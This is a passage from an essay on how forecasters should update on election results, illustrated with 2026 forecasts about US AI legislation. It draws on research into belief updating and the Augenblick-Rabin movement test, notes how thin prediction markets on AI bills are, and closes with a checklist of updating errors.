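Almost everyone updated in the right direction, but their answers varied too little with the strength of the evidence. On average, participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were and the strongest as about two-thirds as informative. They overreacted to evidence weaker than a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, where the right answer was 64 percent, and underreacted to stronger evidence. Earlier experiments of this kind had found mostly underreaction, but those that showed people a single card or its equivalent had never used evidence so weak that the right answer was below 60 percent.

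The results fit a simple formula. If S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, ignoring its sign, then

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

The next table applies this average error to three updates from earlier examples. The likelihood ratios are the same illustrative ones as before.

| Event and forecast | Likelihood ratio | Justified update | Update with the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
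| Bores's defeat, safety statute | 0.95 | 30% to 29% | 30% to 28% |
| Midterms, safety statute | 1.3 | 30% to 36% | 30% to 37% |
| Trump's 2024 victory, survival of Biden's AI order | 0.05 | 51% to 5% | 51% to 12% |

The typical laboratory error doubles the update for the New York primary, but this adds only one percentage point. Someone who cut the forecast from 30 to 20 percent because Bores lost had therefore probably also misjudged what the primary was about. The laboratory error matters more when a forecaster repeats it for every poll, hearing and primary in an election year, because her forecast will then swing about twice as much as the news justifies.

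The same pattern appeared outside the card game. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning during a hypothetical game. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which say little about the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Betting prices for about 260,000 sporting events and some 20 years of S&P 500 option prices also moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little near the end. For the options, the switch came about two weeks before expiry. In June 2026, a law with a deadline at the end of 2027 was still about 18 months from that deadline, and these results suggest that people overreact to news that early.

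Augenblick and colleagues also reported, in an earlier version of the paper, that participants who could buy cards before guessing bought too many that gave weak evidence and too few that gave strong evidence. Reading a week of commentary on one primary may be a similar mistake.

The formula may not fit elections well, because it assumes that people know which way the evidence points. After Bores lost, some people thought the result would frighten legislators, while others thought it had exposed the industry's weakness. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, also found that people who neglect several features of a situation at once can overreact to strong evidence as well as weak. Elections have many features that are easy to neglect, such as who was favored, how safe the seat was and how far away the deadline is, so people can overreact even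 to a dramatic result.

### Frequent, small steps

The best evidence on how skilled forecasters update comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzes more than 400,000 of the team's forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. It measures how often people changed an estimate, how far they moved it and how often they re-entered the same number. Someone who entered 25, 25, 45 and then 9 percent had confirmed one forecast and made two changes, averaging 28 points.

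The most accurate forecasters made many small changes, while less skilled forecasters tended either to confirm their first estimate or to make rare, large revisions. This doesn't prove that small steps cause accuracy, because the people who made small changes did better due to their first estimates, which left them less to correct. Frequent updaters also took in more information and improved over time.

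However, there is some evidence of a causal effect. The researchers gave about half the participants, chosen at random, an hour of training in prediction. According to their account in Scientific American, the trained group made smaller, more frequent updates and was more accurate. The statistical analysis suggested that the smaller updates accounted for part of the improvement.

A forecaster should update during the campaign as the odds change. If she did that before the midterms, her forecast had to move only a few points on election night. If her record shows no changes between elections and a large one after each, she is probably treating old news as new. But she should not split a justified large update into smaller ones. For example, the chance that Biden's AI order would survive fell by more than 40 points in one night.

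### The movement test

To find out whether a single update was too large, a forecaster would need the right likelihood ratio, which nobody knows. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test that needs only the forecasts themselves.

Call a forecast p. Its uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. For a change from p to a new value q,

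movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows p, and by conservation of expected evidence q must average out to p. The right-hand side therefore averages zero, so movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average. Because no uncertainty is left once the question is settled, the expected movement over the life of a question that starts at p equals its initial uncertainty, p(1 − p).

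Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads, which starts at 25 percent. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to 0 and stays there, so the movement is 0.25² = 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100, so the movement is 0.25² + 0.50² = 5/16. Each happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

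#### From 30 to 45 percent and back

Suppose a forecaster gives the safety statute a 30 percent chance. She raises it to 45 percent when senators announce serious negotiations, then returns to 30 when the negotiations stall. The movement is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, about a fifth of what she should expect over the whole life of the question. Her uncertainty is 0.21, the same as at the start.

She may have done everything right, even though this looks like overreaction. Suppose that when she was at 45 percent, she thought the talks had a one in three chance of producing a deal, which would take her to 75 percent, and a two in three chance of collapsing, which would take her back to 30. Weighted by their chances, those two forecasts average to 45, as they should.

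| What happens next | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal, forecast rises to 75% | 1/3 | 0.0900 | 0.0600 |
| Collapse, forecast returns to 30% | 2/3 | 0.0225 | 0.0375 |
| Average | | 0.0450 | 0.0450 |

The averages match, even though she ends up back where she started two times out of three. A single path usually can't show that her updates were too large, because the averages cover every path that could have happened. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a forecast starting at 30 percent would need total movement of about 2.5, or more than 50 round trips between 30 and 45 percent, before the path alone was suspicious at the usual 5 percent level.

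A single path can never prove that a forecast moved too little, either. If no law comes, a forecast may slide from 20 percent to zero one point at a time, with total movement of only 0.002, although the expected total was 0.16. The expected total is higher because it also averages in the futures where the law passes and the forecast jumps.

#### Testing many forecasts

The test becomes useful when a forecaster adds up the movement across many questions. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when total movement is at least 3. If every question started at 30 percent, reaching that total would take about 15 questions, each followed until it was settled. Detecting a modest excess would take many more.

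They ran the test on almost 300 questions from the Good Judgment tournament, with more than 3,000 forecasters, and found that forecasts moved 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so a forecaster can learn something about her own habits from the test. Prices on a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount on average, once the researchers had removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

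The test detects a tendency to drift back toward 50 percent, but it is not the best one for every error. If people overreact to elections and then correct themselves, Augenblick and Rabin think it is probably better to check whether each change tends to reverse the previous one. A forecaster could record how her forecast changed in the week after each of 20 elections and over the following two months. Her first updates were too large if the later changes usually go the other way, and too small if they usually go the same way.

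### Prices on AI legislation

Prediction markets could in theory provide such a record for AI law, but the available prices are too sparse to show whether they changed at around the time of the New York primary or the midterms, or whether they later moved back.

The contract with the most published readings is Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, which was at 28 percent in mid-May 2026 after about $98,000 of trading. A few days later, Orrery's *The market moved* reported that it had fallen 7 points in 24 hours, to 23 percent, on about $150 of trading. ValueTheMarkets' *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* put it at 13 percent on 30 May, and ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* put it at 9 percent in early June, when total trading was still only about $99,000. The price had fallen 19 points on roughly $1,000 of trading,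 with the primary still almost three weeks away.

If a few hundred dollars can move a price this far, nobody could pick out the one-point change that the primary warranted, and a complete price history would not help much. Economists could use ten-minute prices to measure the effect of the 2004 presidential election because the markets they studied were heavily traded.

Other forecasts have similar gaps. In March, Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* reported a 32 percent chance from a Kalshi contract. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* was at 38 percent with six traders in November 2025 and 24 percent with 13 traders in March 2026.

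The only forecast from after the primary is Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which was at 21 percent in late July with 820 forecasters. Manifold's copy of the question had been at 26 percent in May with 34 traders. The lower number may not be a reaction to Bores's defeat, because the two forecasts came from different crowds eleven weeks apart. The question also counted executive orders, so other news could have affected the forecast. The news Metaculus listed as relevant included a weakened order and the administration's request that OpenAI stagger a model's release.

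These questions also closed too early. All of them closed by 3 January 2027, before Bores or a Democratic majority elected in November could have voted on anything. The midterms could have affected these prices only through the behavior of the outgoing Congress, so an unchanged price on 3 November would not have shown that traders thought the result unimportant. A useful contract would close at the end of 2027 or later and attract far more money.

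### What people learned from Carrick Flynn's defeat

Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign in Oregon, which Sam Bankman-Fried backed, shows how much people can read into one result. Flynn came second of nine, behind Andrea Salinas. He belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with money and time.

Before all the votes were counted, one of Flynn's supporters in the effective altruism movement had published seven lessons from the race. The most optimistic was that members of the movement could seriously compete for open seats in Congress. The supporter guessed that more than 30 percent of American effective altruists would have at least a 20 percent chance of getting into Congress if they dedicated themselves to a local community and learned to campaign. Other lessons were that candidates need political experience and recent ties to the district, and that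 crypto money had hurt Flynn but his links to effective altruism had not.

A local Democratic official disputed the optimistic reading, arguing that Flynn came second because so many candidates split the vote and would have lost by more in a smaller field. Fewer than ten Oregonians outside his family had donated to his campaign, while Salinas had received more than 750 contributions from Oregonians. Another critic thought that ten minutes of searching for advice on running for Congress would have turned up most of the lessons. Others replied that the campaign staff must have learned practical things that no guide contains, such as how many volunteers would turn up.

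The lesson about experience had the best support because Bankman-Fried had also backed several candidates with more political experience, most of whom had won or were likely to win. But those candidates may have been favorites anyway, the same problem that makes super PAC win rates misleading. Flynn's defeat added little to what campaign professionals already believed about experience.

Some supporters also drew the wrong conclusion from the odds before the vote. A prediction market gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50 percent chance each, and these supporters argued that the race would be close enough for a little more help to decide it. The odds meant only that traders did not know who would win. With few polls and many undecided voters, a lopsided result was quite likely, and in the end the race was not close.

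Flynn had run on pandemic prevention, but his opponents attacked his donor, his inexperience and his long absence from the state. None of the lessons was about what voters thought of pandemic prevention, so his loss gave someone forecasting a pandemic-prevention law almost no reason to change the forecast.

#### A warning before the New York primary

Shortly before the June 2026 primary, Smith warned that people pay too much attention to who wins. He expected that if Bores won, the people he had urged to donate would think he had been right. If Bores lost by 2,000 votes or more, they would feel shortchanged and be less willing to listen to him about elections. His reasons for supporting Bores would be equally good or bad either way. Bores lost, probably by more than 2,000 votes.

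Smith had seen a similar mistake during the campaign. Many people refused to donate on the day Bores entered the race and became enthusiastic only once others had given. He estimated that a donation on the first day was worth about six times as many votes as one near the end. He also reported hearing that experienced canvassers were afraid to try new methods in case the candidate lost and people blamed the method.

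Smith is right about the general problem, but he did not always follow his own advice. His best evidence that advertising works was the result of a single primary in Iowa. Warning in advance that a defeat would prove little can also protect bad advice from criticism. He could have avoided this by naming a result that would change his mind. To test canvassing, a campaign could choose at random which blocks its volunteers visit and compare turnout there with turnout on the other blocks. This comparison would be better evidence about canvassing than whether the candidate won.

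### A checklist for the months after an election

A forecaster needs only a dated list of her forecasts, with a sentence of explanation for each, to look for these errors.

| Error | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| Overreacting to weak evidence | Across many elections, her later changes tend to undo the first one |
| Underreacting to strong evidence | She keeps moving in the same direction for weeks after a decisive result, without further news |
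| Updating only on election nights | Her list has large changes after votes and none during campaigns |
| Making every result fit the same story | Her notes for a win and for a loss both raise the forecast |
| Counting the same news twice | Her separate updates add up to more than the change she had planned for the combined result |
| Changing the question | Her explanation is about "AI regulation", but the question is about binding duties on developers |
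| Confusing an uncertain race with a close one | She cites even odds as evidence that the margin will be small |
| Trusting a thin market | The price she cites moved several points on a few hundred dollars of trading |
| Judging a method by one result | She would have praised the same campaign if a few voters in every 100 had switched |
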